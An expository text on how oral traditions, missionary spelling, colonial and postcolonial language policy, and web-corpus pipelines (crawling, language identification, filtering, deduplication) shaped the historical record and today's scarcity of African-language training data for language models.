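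People who expected to argue over a chief's seniority also had a reason to remember more kings, because a long list could support their case. On the Gold Coast, in today's Ghana, the British governed through chiefs, so officials had to decide which chiefs were senior, who could succeed them and what land they controlled. In 1917 the ruler of Mankessim argued that the stool of Komenda (the carved seat that stands for its chief's office) was senior to that of Nkusukum because thirteen kings had reigned in Komenda and only three in Nkusukum.

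Written lists have the same defect. The Sumerian King List, which scribes copied onto clay tablets about four thousand years ago, gives its first king a reign of 28,800 years. Historians still use the later part, where they can compare it with other inscriptions. They can treat African lists similarly by trusting a list's order more than its length, looking for the same rulers in neighbours' traditions and dated documents, and giving a range of dates instead of a single year.

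### Printed books in spoken accounts

Feedback occurs when information from written sources enters an oral tradition. A historian may then mistake that information for independent evidence. In *The Problem of Feedback in Oral Tradition*, Henige (1973) traced feedback in four coastal states that he loosely called Fante, where literacy was high and many early books mentioned local history.

A Portuguese fleet landed at Elmina in January 1482. In *Watch the Waves of the Sea*, Holsey (2011) describes asking residents in 2001 to talk about the town's history in any way they liked. Many chose the story of King Kwamena Ansa, who told the Portuguese captain to be like the waves, which reach the shore and go back again. The king eventually gave in and let the Portuguese build their fort.

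Henige found that Ansa did not appear in Elmina's king lists until the 1920s and 1930s, when residents were reading European histories to help them in colonial courts. The apparent five-century memory of him may therefore have come from those books. In 1903 an Elmina man named J. Rhule wrote a long letter about the origins of the town and its neighbours, and he seemed to know nothing of Ansa. J. Sylvanus Wartemberg, the head of an Elmina clan, published a history of the town around 1950. His sources included printed books and some hand-copied papers he had found in a rubbish heap, and his king list closely resembled one from an official hearing in 1934.

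Feedback from printed books can add true information to an oral tradition. In 1913 the chiefs of Komenda sent the government a history of their stool that they had compiled from printed books. It came close to the right date because one of these books was by Willem Bosman, a Dutch trader who had written about the Komenda wars of the 1690s as they happened. A historian therefore cannot use the chiefs' history as independent confirmation of Bosman's account.

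Writers also copy one another. James Clarke took his 1803 account of the Portuguese landing from the Portuguese historian João de Barros, and W. W. Claridge took his from Clarke for his 1915 history of the Gold Coast, so the three books provide only one independent account. The earliest European writers also disagreed about who Ansa was. Barros called "Caramansa" the lord of a village, while an earlier Portuguese chronicler wrote that the local people called him king. A traveller who had visited in 1479 thought that "caramanse" was the title of a viceroy. Henige believed that if the man was a king at all, he probably ruled the neighbouring state of Fetu.

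*Literacy's Feedback on Historical Analysis Revisited* summarises Holsey's reply to Henige. Holsey accepts that information moves back and forth between books and speech, but wants historians to look for political aims in the written sources as well. Elmina's residents have used the story to support nationalism and to protest against their economic position. Like the Gogo famine story, the Elmina story is better evidence of what later tellers thought than of the event itself.

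Historians can detect feedback by checking oral accounts against earlier documents. Henige could identify Ansa as a late addition because earlier lists and letters survived. Feedback is much harder to detect where nobody wrote anything down before the printed books arrived. *Fieldwork, Orality, Text* (2011), which discusses Gabon, adds that material from the Bible and the Qur'an has entered oral accounts in the same way.

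### Tradition and present politics

Some anthropologists went further and treated traditions as statements about the present. In this view, which owes much to Malinowski, people tell stories about the past to justify their current institutions, and change the stories when the institutions change. In 1963, the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary critic Ian Watt gave an example from the kingdom of Gonja, in northern Ghana. When the story of its founding was first recorded, at the start of the twentieth century, Gonja had seven divisions, and people said that its founder had seven sons, each of whom ruled a division. Two divisions later disappeared, and when the story was recorded again sixty years after the first time, people said that the founder had five sons.

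The Gonja case shows that a tradition can change quickly and leave no sign that it has. Traditions may still preserve information about the past, however. The spread of village accents supports what Kuba elders said about a king three centuries earlier, which would be strange if they had been describing only the politics of their own day. A sensible rule is to be most suspicious of whatever a tradition's keepers had most reason to change, such as who was senior to whom, and less suspicious of incidental details.

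Accounts of peace and unity in oral traditions are also suspect. The Nigerian historian Jacob Ade Ajayi observed, in a paper that Schulte Nordholt discusses, that oral traditions helped create consensus by emphasising periods of stability and playing down conflict and poor leadership. A historian who relied on them alone might therefore overestimate how harmonious precolonial Africa was.

Written sources can serve politics just as directly. Archibald Dalzel, whose history of Dahomey Hegel seems to have used, opposed the abolition of the slave trade and so had an interest in making the kingdom look savage. Historians can compare oral and written sources for some events. Garcia's *Archives et tradition orale* (1976) does this for the French conquest of Dahomey in the 1890s, when the French replaced one king with another and both sides left accounts.

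### What transcription loses

Historians usually work from a transcript, which leaves out most of a performance. A griot may sing or chant, change pace, and respond to a patron sitting in front of him. The same line can be praise at a wedding and a warning at an installation. A reader who does not know the occasion can easily mistake a compliment for a statement of fact. The historian also loses the chance to ask questions. Vansina later noted that living people, unlike documents, can correct a researcher who has misunderstood them.

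Publication tends to favour one version of a tradition over others. In 1960 the historian Djibril Tamsir Niane published the epic of Sundiata in French prose, based on the account of a single griot, Mamadou Kouyaté. Griots who serve other families give more space to their own patrons' ancestors, but far more people have read Niane's book than have heard those griots perform. The printed version may then influence later performances, which is another example of feedback.

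Kouyaté also told his readers that he had sworn to teach only what he was allowed to teach and to keep the rest hidden. Such rules can also restrict who may listen. Every seven years, griots from the village of Kela recite the epic inside a sacred hut at Kangaba, in Mali, while the public stays outside, and they do not allow recordings. Publishing a transcript removes these limits on the audience. Sound recordings, which people now also make to train language models, preserve the voice but have the same problem.

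Writers also add details when they record oral accounts. *Tears of Rain*, a study of the Nkoya people of Zambia, examines a history that a local author named Shimunika wrote from such accounts. Shimunika added exact dates, including 1849 for the arrival of representatives of the neighbouring Lozi. His informants did not date events by calendar year, and the 1849 date is unreliable. A reader who saw only the finished book would probably trust it more than the rest of the account.

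### Dike and the General History of Africa

The Nigerian historian Kenneth Onwuka Dike did as much as anyone to bring oral sources into the universities. He earned his doctorate in London in 1950 with a study of trade and politics in the Niger Delta, which drew on British records and testimony he had gathered in the delta. He then built up the history department at Ibadan and, valuing written sources as well as oral ones, founded Nigeria's national archives. In December 1962 he presided over the first international congress of Africanists, in Accra, where scholars discussed plans for a history of the whole continent.

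UNESCO adopted the plan in 1964, the year after Trevor-Roper's lectures, and Dike chaired the first meeting of experts in Abidjan in 1966. The project began with fieldwork, mainly to collect oral traditions. Specialists met in Niamey in 1967 and Ouagadougou in 1968. The experts wanted regional centres in West Africa where staff could learn to collect and analyse the material. From 1971 a committee of 39 scholars took charge of the writing. At least four of the seven members of its executive bureau had to be African.

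Under the committee's guidelines, the history would cover Africa as a whole, admit disagreement, introduce "the values of oral tradition" and view the continent "essentially from the inside". It would also largely be African authors' own account of their civilisations.

The *General History* achieved some of this late or only in part. UNESCO had planned to finish it between 1965 and 1975, but the first volume did not appear until 1981, and the first phase of the project ended in 1999. African authorship also varied between volumes. In the first volume, on method and prehistory, 12 of the 28 numbered chapters had at least one African author, going by the nationalities in the table of contents. One reason may be that few Africans had yet had the chance to train as archaeologists. In the seventh volume, on colonial rule, 21 of the 30 chapters had at least one African author.

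Schulte Nordholt identifies a deeper problem in how the project treated oral tradition. The first volume included a chapter by Vansina on how to criticise traditions, but elsewhere contributors wrote about them as a pure source that could take researchers back to an Africa unspoiled by colonialism. At a UNESCO symposium in Dakar in 1982, participants hoped that teaching oral traditions would restore a sense of community and help form citizens of the new states. Ajayi insisted that traditions be assessed critically before they were used in schools. But the project was meant to unite nations through their past, so it had a political interest in its sources, much as the chiefs of Komenda had.

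Promoters of oral tradition also favoured writing, perhaps without intending to. They often repeated Hampaté Bâ's saying that when an old man dies in Africa, a library burns. This implies that knowledge disappears unless somebody writes it down, although in a tradition the old man has taught it to others. Hampaté Bâ had reason to worry, since colonial rule and schooling had disrupted that teaching, but the effort to save the traditions consisted mostly of writing them down. The image of the specialist griot was also West African, which Schulte Nordholt connects with the number of West Africans among the editors.

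The project's organisers wanted to reach as many Africans as possible, and eight thick volumes were unlikely to do that on their own. In 2009 UNESCO began a second phase to turn the volumes into curricula and teaching materials for African schools. It released volumes 9 to 11 in 2025.

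## How African languages came to be written down

UNESCO published the *General History* first in English and French, the languages in which African schools had taught people to read long books. Some African languages already had a literature in Ethiopic or Arabic script. Most others first appeared in print in Latin-alphabet spellings that missionaries and their African assistants devised in the nineteenth or early twentieth century.

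The way missions and governments handled African languages could be a cause of today's shortage of text in those languages, because it affected who learned to write, in which language, and what printers produced. By contrast, the link between colonial historians and language models may be only a resemblance.

### Tsonga

In 1875 the Swiss missionaries Paul Berthoud and Ernest Creux settled in the Spelonken hills, in what is now north-eastern South Africa. They planned to work in Sesotho, which French missionaries further south had already put into writing, because using the existing books would save time and money. Harries (1987) recounts in *The Roots of Ethnicity* that the plan failed because hardly anyone understood them. When one woman told Berthoud's wife Eugénie that she did not know how to pray because she could not speak to God in Sesotho, Eugénie advised her to improve her Sesotho.

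The Swiss were living among refugees and migrants from all over southern Mozambique, who had no common language and no common name for themselves. Other people in the hills called them Gwamba, which had come to mean something like "easterners". Paul's brother Henri compared Gwamba speech to a fruit salad. He wrote a grammar and word list for the mixture that the mission was already using, most of which came from one area near the Limpopo river. He then treated it as the standard language of a "nation" of three to four million people, and classed the other varieties as dialects or patois. The mission later replaced the name Gwamba with Thonga, now Tsonga.

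In 1885 Henri Berthoud thought these varieties differed enough to require an interpreter, but he later wrote that most of the people he counted as Thonga could understand the mission's books. Harries suspects that Berthoud relied on hearsay, since he had not travelled through much of the area. Basotho and Tsonga Christians helped to devise the spelling. The African Language Association of Southern Africa (ALASA) lists early forms that followed Sesotho practice, such as *dyambo*, now *dyambu*.

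The first book in Tsonga, a Bible reader with hymns, appeared in 1883, and an elementary school reader followed a year later. Migrant workers carried such books to places where the mission had no staff. Until 1938, every author who published in Tsonga was a missionary. The mission, and later the government, had a monopoly on publishing.

### Shona

By 1900 seven denominations had missions in different districts of Southern Rhodesia, today's Zimbabwe, and each spelled the local Shona dialect in its own way. Herbert Chimhundu describes what followed in his introduction to the 2005 reprint of Clement Doke's *Report on The Unification of The Shona Dialects*. The missionaries began discussing a common spelling in 1903, because separate Bibles for small populations cost too much. Each defended the dialect of his own district, and after 25 years they gave up and asked the government for an expert.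 By then the government would subsidise schoolbooks for Mashonaland, the main Shona-speaking province, only if the missions agreed on a single version.

The expert was Doke, a linguist from Johannesburg, who arrived in 1929. He based the spelling on Zezuru, the dialect around the capital, because it had all the sounds he needed, its speakers pronounced them fairly uniformly, and it lay in the middle of the country. Missions also affected the result. Three missionaries sat on his committee to represent four dialects. Korekore, in the north-east, had no mission headquarters and no one to represent it, and Doke advised dictionary makers to include its words only sparingly.

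Shona has two *b* sounds, which distinguish the verb "touch" from the word for butter. Doke gave one of them a special letter, ɓ. Critics disliked such letters, and in 1955 a committee replaced them with ordinary ones, which left some letters representing two sounds. A second revision in 1967 settled on *bata* for "touch" and *bhata* for butter. Software that processes Shona books from before and after these changes will encounter the same words in different spellings.

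The common spelling made it worthwhile to print more. A New Testament in "Union Shona" appeared in 1941, and from 1956 a Literature Bureau promoted writing in Shona and Ndebele. Chimhundu gives Doke much of the credit for Shona's growth into one of the region's major literary languages.

Doke's advice was worse for smaller languages. He told the government to recognise only Shona and Ndebele. He would allow Kalanga, spoken in the south-west, in schools but not as an official language, and he advised against publishing any books in Lilima or Nambya, which he classed as forms of Kalanga. Even for Ndebele, he recommended that schools use Zulu books instead, and Ndebele did not replace Zulu as a school examination subject until about 1971. His advice almost certainly led to more writing in Shona, because several missions could now share one set of books, and to less in Nambya.

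### English, French and Portuguese after independence

Most mission books were for beginners. The Southern Rhodesian government allowed teachers to use African languages in the first years of school, and pupils who stayed longer moved on to English. French colonial schools taught mainly in French from the start. In Portuguese Angola, a 1921 decree barred missions from teaching in African languages except for religious instruction, and restricted printing in them. Africans who learned to write at length therefore usually did so in a European language, and courts, ministries and newspapers gave them good reasons to keep using it.

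Schools' choice of which African languages to teach also had lasting effects. *Ibom NLP* (2025), a project on minority languages of southern Nigeria, notes that colonial schooling encouraged only a few languages, which gained prestige over the rest. Today's datasets still concentrate on widely spoken and official languages. The project produced what its researchers believe are the first collections of matching sentences for English and Anaang and for English and Oro.

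Most independent governments kept the colonial language for official business. It belonged to no single ethnic group, schoolbooks in dozens of languages would have been expensive, and the new officials had been educated in it. Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025) report in *Where Are We?* that Nigeria recognises three of its 512 indigenous languages at the regional level, while Ghana recognises ten of 73 for institutional use. Recognition may also mean little in practice. Swahili is an official language of the African Union, but they found the Union's website and documents in English and French.

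Twenty-five years after Zimbabwe became independent in 1980, Chimhundu wrote that neither Shona nor Ndebele was a language of instruction or official record. The 2013 constitution went much further than Doke had, making 16 languages official, including Kalanga and Nambya, though official status does not guarantee that books will be published in them.

Radio and television use African languages more than newspapers do. Broadcasts leave no text behind, however, unless somebody transcribes them.

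### Policy, data and model scores

Adebara and colleagues tried to connect this history to how well language models perform. They gathered 30 public datasets covering 517 African languages into a benchmark called Sahara and counted the datasets for each language. Amharic had eleven, Yoruba ten and Hausa nine. Only 45 languages had more than one. The other 472 had one dataset each, which could test only whether a model identified the language of a sentence.

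They then tested 13 models on tasks such as translation, summarising and answering questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that newer ones have since overtaken, did best overall. It averaged about 19 when translating into English on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation. It averaged only 9 to 11 when translating from English or French into African languages. Most of the Llama models did best in Swahili, which the researchers attributed to the amount of Swahili text available.

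The study concludes that language policy directly affects how well models perform, but its evidence is a correlation. Languages with official status tend to have more datasets, and languages with more data tend to get better results. The study did not separate policy from other causes. It reports that the 45 languages with several datasets mostly have official status or are spoken by a large part of their country's population, and either could explain why they have more datasets. The number of datasets also depends on where researchers live and what they can get funding for.

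Speaker numbers alone are not a good explanation either. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) points out that Fula, Wolof, Hausa, Oromo and Kinyarwanda all have many speakers, yet models do much worse in them than in English on the Sahara benchmark. The policy explanation also fits Kinyarwanda poorly, because it is an official language of Rwanda and almost everyone there speaks it.

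A stronger test would compare similar languages under different policies, or follow one language before and after a change in policy. Hausa would be a good candidate, because the British ruled most of its speakers in what is now Nigeria while the French ruled those in Niger. Researchers could count the Hausa books, newspapers and web pages produced in each country, and adjust for population and income.

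There is better evidence for the earlier part of the causal chain. The government of Southern Rhodesia made schoolbook funding conditional on a standard language, and its adviser recommended against anyone publishing in Nambya. These decisions concerned the supply of text, and the people who made them recorded their reasons. Nobody has measured how much of today's text shortage they caused.

### The Bible as training text

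Missions printed scripture first, and it still makes up much of the online text in small languages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) sorts its web collection into 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 1,320 of them, about 70%, more than half the documents came from Bible-related sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects. Most of this was Bible content.

The figure covers the whole world, not only Africa, and it probably overstates how religious the web is in these languages. The team sorted pages with language identification software, which learns each language from samples. *ConLID* (2025), which examines a version of that software's training data, lists 1,254 languages whose only samples came from the Bible. Software trained on such samples may recognise religious text in these languages but miss other pages. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) cites a lower figure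 from an audit of another web collection, MADLAD-400, which found "significant amounts" of Bible data in 141 of 498 languages. However, the auditors did not count how often Bible data made up the majority.

Larger languages have more varied text, but religious publishers still supply many of their translations. For Yoruba, *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (2021) used 30,760 Bible verse pairs and 459,871 sentence pairs from Jehovah's Witness publications. The second source is about fifteen times larger. It is also more useful for modern language because its magazines cover subjects such as health and family life.

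Developers have good reasons to use this material. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project covering 1,600 languages, notes that the Bible exists in more than 2,000 languages, often under permissive licences. Translators keep the chapter and verse numbers, so a program can match each verse with its equivalent in any other language. Recordings of religious texts are also useful. *DONDO* (2026), a set of speech recognition models for 27 language varieties, was trained mainly on people reading such texts aloud. The transcripts were consistent and carefully proofread, and some languages had no other standardised writing. A model trained this way learns the sounds of a language and which of them can occur together, and developers can then adapt it to ordinary speech with fairly few recordings.

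A model trained on the written Bible can learn spelling, common words, much of the grammar and how sentences correspond to those in other languages, but it learns far less about how people talk today. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2024) found religious texts among the sources of at least twelve papers, and warns that the vocabulary of these texts is archaic and a poor fit for medicine, law or news. Tests that also use biblical text can hide this weakness. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025), a study of translation for Guinea-Bissau Creole, criticises earlier work that trained systems on some parts of the Bible and tested them on others. A good score on such a test is weak evidence that a system can translate a clinic leaflet.

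A Bible translation also adds almost no local knowledge. A model trained only on the Tsonga Bible could learn to describe a king, a harvest or a migration in Tsonga, but the only kings it learned about would be from the ancient Near East.

### Were these languages made low-resource?

Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, argue that languages with little data "have been made resource-poor" by centuries of marginalisation. Colonial powers imposed English, French and Portuguese, which became the languages of official documents and academic publishing, and developers now train models on these texts. The paper presents no new data for this argument. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) puts more weight on Western institutions' failure to invest in African languages, which is a different charge because an institution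 can neglect a language without having suppressed it. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) lists colonial suppression alongside weak policies since independence and speakers' own belief that their languages are inferior.

In one sense, the claim is wrong for many languages. Tsonga, for example, had no books before missionaries came, so the missionaries increased the amount of text in the language. The claim is more plausible if it means that African languages have less text than they would have if schools and governments had used them. Comparing languages with different histories helps to test this.

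Apart from forms of Arabic, only three African languages are among the 80 largest in the collection of Penedo and colleagues, ranked by storage size. They are Afrikaans, with 1.6 billion words, Swahili, with 570 million, and Amharic, with 240 million. All three had long support from a state:

- South Africa's white governments made Afrikaans official in 1925 and used it in courts, schools and universities. Azime and colleagues found that it also ranks second among African languages by number of Wikipedia articles, behind Egyptian Arabic.
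- German and British officials used Swahili in their administration of East Africa, and independent Tanzania made it the language of primary schools and government.
- Amharic was the language of the Ethiopian state, which escaped colonial rule except for an Italian occupation from 1936 to 1941.

This pattern is good evidence that government use matters. It also shows that colonial rule did not always hold back African languages, since it helped Swahili spread.

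But Amharic is still short of text. It has well over 50 million speakers and about four words in the collection for each of them, while Afrikaans has more than 200 for each of its roughly seven million first-language speakers. Welsh, with fewer than a million speakers, has 523 million words, over twice as many as Amharic. Amharic words carry more meaning, but not nearly enough to explain these gaps. Income and internet access probably explain much of the rest. Ethiopia is far poorer than Wales, and Afrikaans had many wealthy speakers and a supportive state.

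*On the Preservation of Africa's Cultural Heritage* (El Louadi, 2024) collects figures, many of them second-hand, on such obstacles. A gigabyte of mobile data cost an average of $27.41 in Malawi, and some African governments taxed the creation of digital content at up to 15%. High costs help explain why Africans put less online in any language. A Zimbabwean's choice to write online in English instead of Shona is better explained by schooling, the larger audience for English and, as Adebara and colleagues note, the lack of spell checkers and other tools for many African languages.

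Many of Nigeria's 500 or so languages have few speakers and would probably have little text under any government. The claim that a language was made low-resource is therefore much stronger for Hausa or Yoruba, which have tens of millions of speakers, than for a language spoken in only a few villages.

Independent governments share the responsibility, although they inherited teachers, textbooks and examinations in European languages. Somalia shows how much a government could change. Neither the British nor the Italians had given Somali an official spelling, and Somalis disagreed for years over whether to use Latin, Arabic or a script of their own. In 1972 the military government chose the Latin alphabet, and within a few years it used Somali in offices and schools. The state collapsed in 1991, along with most of the institutions that produced Somali text.

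## How training corpora select and lose African text

Suppose a teacher in Uganda writes down her clan's history in Luganda, the language of the kingdom of Buganda. A language model can learn from it only if someone posts the text on a public website, a crawler (a program that collects web pages) finds the site, software recognises the language, and the page passes several filters. Even then, the developer may give Luganda so little weight in training that the model learns almost nothing from the page.

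Many developers start with Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Data Science for Social Impact, a lab at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, works on models for 40 African languages. Its *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) puts the share of Common Crawl pages in an African language at 0.057%. At that rate, about 1.2 million of the 2.14 billion pages Common Crawl collected in August 2026 would be in African languages. When Penedo and colleagues built the FineWeb2 collection from the archive, their software identified about 40% of all pages as English, roughly 700 times the African share.

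### Pages that the crawler never reaches

Much African writing is not on the open web. Most of the African-language speakers Azime and colleagues surveyed had trouble finding anything online in their own languages. People also write a great deal on WhatsApp and Facebook, which public crawlers mostly cannot access. Quartz's *South African scientists use news headlines to power AI* describes a dataset of a few hundred headlines in Setswana and Sepedi, two of South Africa's official languages, that researchers compiled from the national broadcaster's Facebook page. By then, OpenAI's GPT-3 had been trained on more than 290 billion English words. Some governments now ask for text directly. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that Togo has invited its citizens to send in texts, recordings and translations.

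A public page also needs a crawler to find it. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) explains that each month's crawl starts from a list of "seed" domains and explores outwards. The crawler also takes more pages from domains that are well connected to the rest of the web. If the teacher posts her history on a school website that no other site links to, the crawler may never visit it. In *Expanding the Language and Cultural Coverage of Common Crawl*, Ortiz Suarez (2024) acknowledged that the archive had always been skewed towards English, and asked speakers of other languages to suggest addresses. By September 2025, 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025).

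Data Science for Social Impact, the Pretoria lab, ran its own campaign, in which 85 people in 19 countries chose 700 web addresses in 34 languages. Common Crawl's late-2025 crawl then collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains, which the lab describes as a 38-fold expansion in African domains. Pages in African languages rose by 343,000. Setswana pages increased by 279% over the previous crawl, pages in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, by 259%, and Luganda pages by 160%.

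These figures suggest that many pages were missing only because the crawler did not have their addresses. But crawls vary from month to month, and the lab did not compare these languages with others that had no new addresses, so some of the growth may have had other causes. The increase of 343,000 is also only about 1% of the 28.75 million pages. Most pages on these sites were probably in English, French or another large language, or in African languages that Common Crawl's software does not recognise.

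### Pages with the wrong language label

Developers select text by its language label, so a Luganda page labelled as English will not enter a Luganda corpus. Common Crawl labels its pages with CLD2, a program that Google released in 2013. CLD2 covers 158 languages, including only 30 of the 517 covered by AfroLID, a labeller built for Africa. This helps explain why Common Crawl has labels for just 28 African languages. Pages in any other African language get the wrong label or none.

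The 0.057% figure is therefore an estimate that depends on the language-identification software. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists Swati, an official language of Eswatini and South Africa, at 0.0000% of the August 2026 crawl. That rounded figure means fewer than about 1,100 pages were labelled as Swati. The crawl could contain little Swati, the software could fail to recognise it, or both. Such software could cover many more African languages than CLD2 does. *AfroScope* (2026), a project on identifying African languages, draws on existing collections that each have labelled text in more than 500 of them.

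In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) measured how well language labellers work on real web pages. They used existing software to find pages that were probably in each language, then asked more than 80 volunteers to highlight the lines that really were. The test has 373,230 lines in 109 languages and varieties. The team scored eight labellers on F1, which combines precision (*P*, the share of lines with a label that deserve it) and recall (*R*, the share of lines in a language that get the right label). F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are.

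On the languages it supports, GlotLID averaged 93.0 out of 100 on Bible text but only 68.6 on web text. It covers more languages than any other labeller in the study, but for many small languages its training samples were mainly religious. CLD2 averaged 79.3 on web text, though on fewer and generally larger languages. AfroLID averaged 43.5 on the 23 test languages it supports.

On African languages in a pooled sample from six tests, including CommonLID, GlotLID scored 90.6 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 66.6. On 76 widely supported languages, GPT-5 was less than two points behind. Data Science for Social Impact mistakenly reports the gap of about 24 points between large general-purpose models and specialist labellers as a CommonLID result. The comparison explains little about how corpora lose text, since labelling billions of pages with a large model would be slow and expensive, and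 most developers use small programs such as GlotLID.

CommonLID also covers some African languages poorly, with 16,455 lines of Hausa but only four of Zulu and none of Setswana. Existing labellers chose the candidate pages, so text that none of them recognised was unlikely to be included. Some volunteers could contribute little because the organisers had found so few pages in their languages.

Wrong labels also bring unrelated text into African corpora. GlotLID labelled a French line about a Calvin Klein magazine as Northern Sotho, and an Uzbek heading about birthday messages as Hausa. Such mistakes are rare, but a small language has so few real pages that rare mistakes can outnumber them. If a language makes up a fraction *x* of the web, *R* is the labeller's recall and *f* is the fraction of other pages that it wrongly gives that label, then

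precision = *xR* / (*xR* + (1 − *x*)*f*).

If a language had 10,000 pages out of a billion, a labeller with 90% recall would find 9,000 of them. With a false positive rate *f* of 0.02%, GlotLID's average for African languages in the CommonLID study, it would also mislabel about 200,000 pages in other languages as this one. Only about 4% of the pages it labelled as this language would be in it.

In a check by Penedo and colleagues, native speakers accepted only 35 of 2,000 pages that GlotLID had labelled as Moroccan Arabic. A further filter, which looked for typically Moroccan words, kept 31 of the 35 but also about 700 wrong pages, so only 4% of the pages it kept were correct. FineWeb2 nevertheless lists about 2.4 million documents in Moroccan Arabic, more than in Afrikaans or Swahili. If the audit is representative, fewer than 100,000 of those documents are in Moroccan Arabic.

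A developer can reduce such errors by rejecting labels the software is unsure about. For Swahili, Penedo and colleagues set a confidence threshold of 30%, which removed 64% of the pages labelled Swahili. A small model trained on the remaining pages scored 10.9 on a set of Swahili tests, compared with 8.8 for one trained on all the pages. A stricter threshold, which removed 70%, led to a slightly higher score. Most of the rejected pages were therefore probably noise or other languages, although nobody counted how much good Swahili was among them.

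The Pretoria lab was stricter still. Its software shortlisted 892,000 pages from the enlarged crawl, and the lab accepted a page only if AfroLID and GlotLID identified the same language. That left 109,062 pages, or 12%. Many of the rejected pages were surely not in African languages, but requiring two labellers to agree also excludes pages that are. If each recognised 80% of the Luganda pages and their errors were independent, both would recognise only 64%. The two labellers also have only 401 languages in common, so no page in any other language could pass.

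### Filters and duplicates

Next, developers try to remove spam, menus and garbled text with simple rules. Penedo and colleagues discarded pages with fewer than 50 words, whatever the language. This rule may treat closely related languages differently because of how they divide words. "I love you" is one word in Zulu, *ngiyakuthanda*, and four in Northern Sotho, *ke a go rata*. A short Zulu news item could fail a test that its Northern Sotho translation would pass. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which describes another multilingual web collection, also criticizes filters with fixed thresholds, because average word counts vary between languages and datasets.

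Penedo and colleagues adapted several other rules to each language, such as the limits on average word length. They checked their choices by training more than 200 small models on differently filtered text in nine languages. Filtering improved the results in all nine, but Swahili was the only sub-Saharan language among them. Most African languages had too few suitable tests, and often too little text, to find out whether the rules helped.

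A filter meant to remove mislabelled pages from smaller languages also discarded genuine Nigerian Pidgin. It required each page to contain words that were common in its language and rare in others. Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, so few words qualified, and the filter rejected genuine pages, including some from the BBC's Pidgin service. The filter's developers restored pages whose web addresses contained terms such as "pidgin", "naija" or ".ng", but a Pidgin story without any of these terms in its address could still be excluded.

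Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana with about a million speakers, had the opposite problem. After labelling, the team had two terabytes of supposed Dagbani, almost twice as much text as the finished collection has in French. Most of it was English and German. The team had expected to remove such pages by requiring each page to contain at least two of the language's most common words. But the list of common Dagbani words came from Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had pasted in English articles to translate later, so it was full of English words. After the team cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the rule removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

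Deduplication removes pages that nearly match others. Software breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and compares small numerical fingerprints of these runs. With the settings Penedo and colleagues used, two pages that share a fraction *s* of their runs count as duplicates with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 92% if they share four-fifths and about 5% if they share half. The team kept one page from each group of duplicates. The benefit of deduplication differed between languages but was neither smaller nor larger for those with little text, so there is no clear sign that it hurts African languages in particular.

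Deduplication could remove evidence that a historian would want, because Vansina's method depends on comparing versions of the same tradition. Most versions of a story would differ enough to survive. But two transcripts of a praise poem that singers learn by heart might differ only in one ancestor's name, and deduplication would probably keep just one.

Penedo and colleagues later put some repetition back. They noticed that pages with a moderate number of copies tended to be better than pages with none or very many, so they repeated the best groups up to ten times, which usually improved the models. A page that exists in a single copy, as the teacher's history probably would, is not repeated.

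### What remains

AfirkaLLM combined its crawled pages with existing collections, including FineWeb2 and Wikipedia, into a set of about 26.6 million documents. It removed some nine million that were too short and one million exact duplicates, leaving 16.5 million. By the lab's count, these contain 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages.

Afrikaans and Swahili account for about half of these tokens, and five languages account for two-thirds. The other 251 languages share about 6.2 billion tokens. Of these, 173 have fewer than a million tokens each and about 19 million in total, a tenth of one percent of the collection. They average roughly 110,000 tokens each, about as much text as one novel. Half of all the languages have fewer than 100,000 tokens, and 86 have fewer than 10,000.

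Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. If a developer added the whole AfirkaLLM collection to a corpus of that size, it would supply about one token in 800, and its 173 smallest languages together one in 800,000. Token counts also tend to overstate the amount of text in African languages. With the tokenizer that Penedo and colleagues used, an average Swahili word takes 1.84 tokens and an English word 1.31, so a million tokens of Swahili contain almost 30% fewer words than a million tokens of English.

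Developers can give small languages more weight by sampling their text at a higher rate than its share of the corpus. A common method is to raise each language's token count *n* to a power α between 0 and 1 and divide the training run in proportion to *n*^α. Suppose a corpus has a trillion tokens of English and 100 million of Hausa, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. With α = 0.5, the ratio falls to 100 to 1. A run of a trillion tokens would then include about 10 billion tokens of Hausa, repeating the same 100 million about 100 times.

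Repetition cannot fully replace new text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating a corpus up to about four times worked nearly as well as adding fresh text, but that the benefit of further repetition shrank quickly. A developer who relied on weighting alone would risk having the model memorise the text of a few Hausa websites.

### Which languages count as African

In a report for the African research network Masakhane, Azime and colleagues compared two sources that many developers use. African languages account for less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2 and less than 5% of Wikipedia articles, while German alone accounts for 4.6% of Wikipedia articles. They counted 341 active Wikipedia editions in June 2025, of which 53 were in African languages.

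Much of the difference between the two shares comes from Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia. It has about 1.6 million articles, or 2.5% of the world total of 65 million, so it must account for more than half of the African share. Most of its articles are very short, and editors created them in bulk with bots and templates. An article count gives a one-line entry about a French village the same weight as a long history of Cairo.

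The African total for FineWeb2 also depends on what one counts. Using figures from Penedo and colleagues, the table adds up the documents in the African languages that are among FineWeb2's 80 largest, and compares that sum with the roughly five billion documents in the whole collection.

| Languages counted | Documents | Share of FineWeb2 |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili and Amharic | 1.6 million | 0.03% |
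| Also Afrikaans | 3.6 million | 0.07% |
| Also Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic | 6.8 million | 0.14% |
| Also Standard Arabic | 68.8 million | 1.4% |

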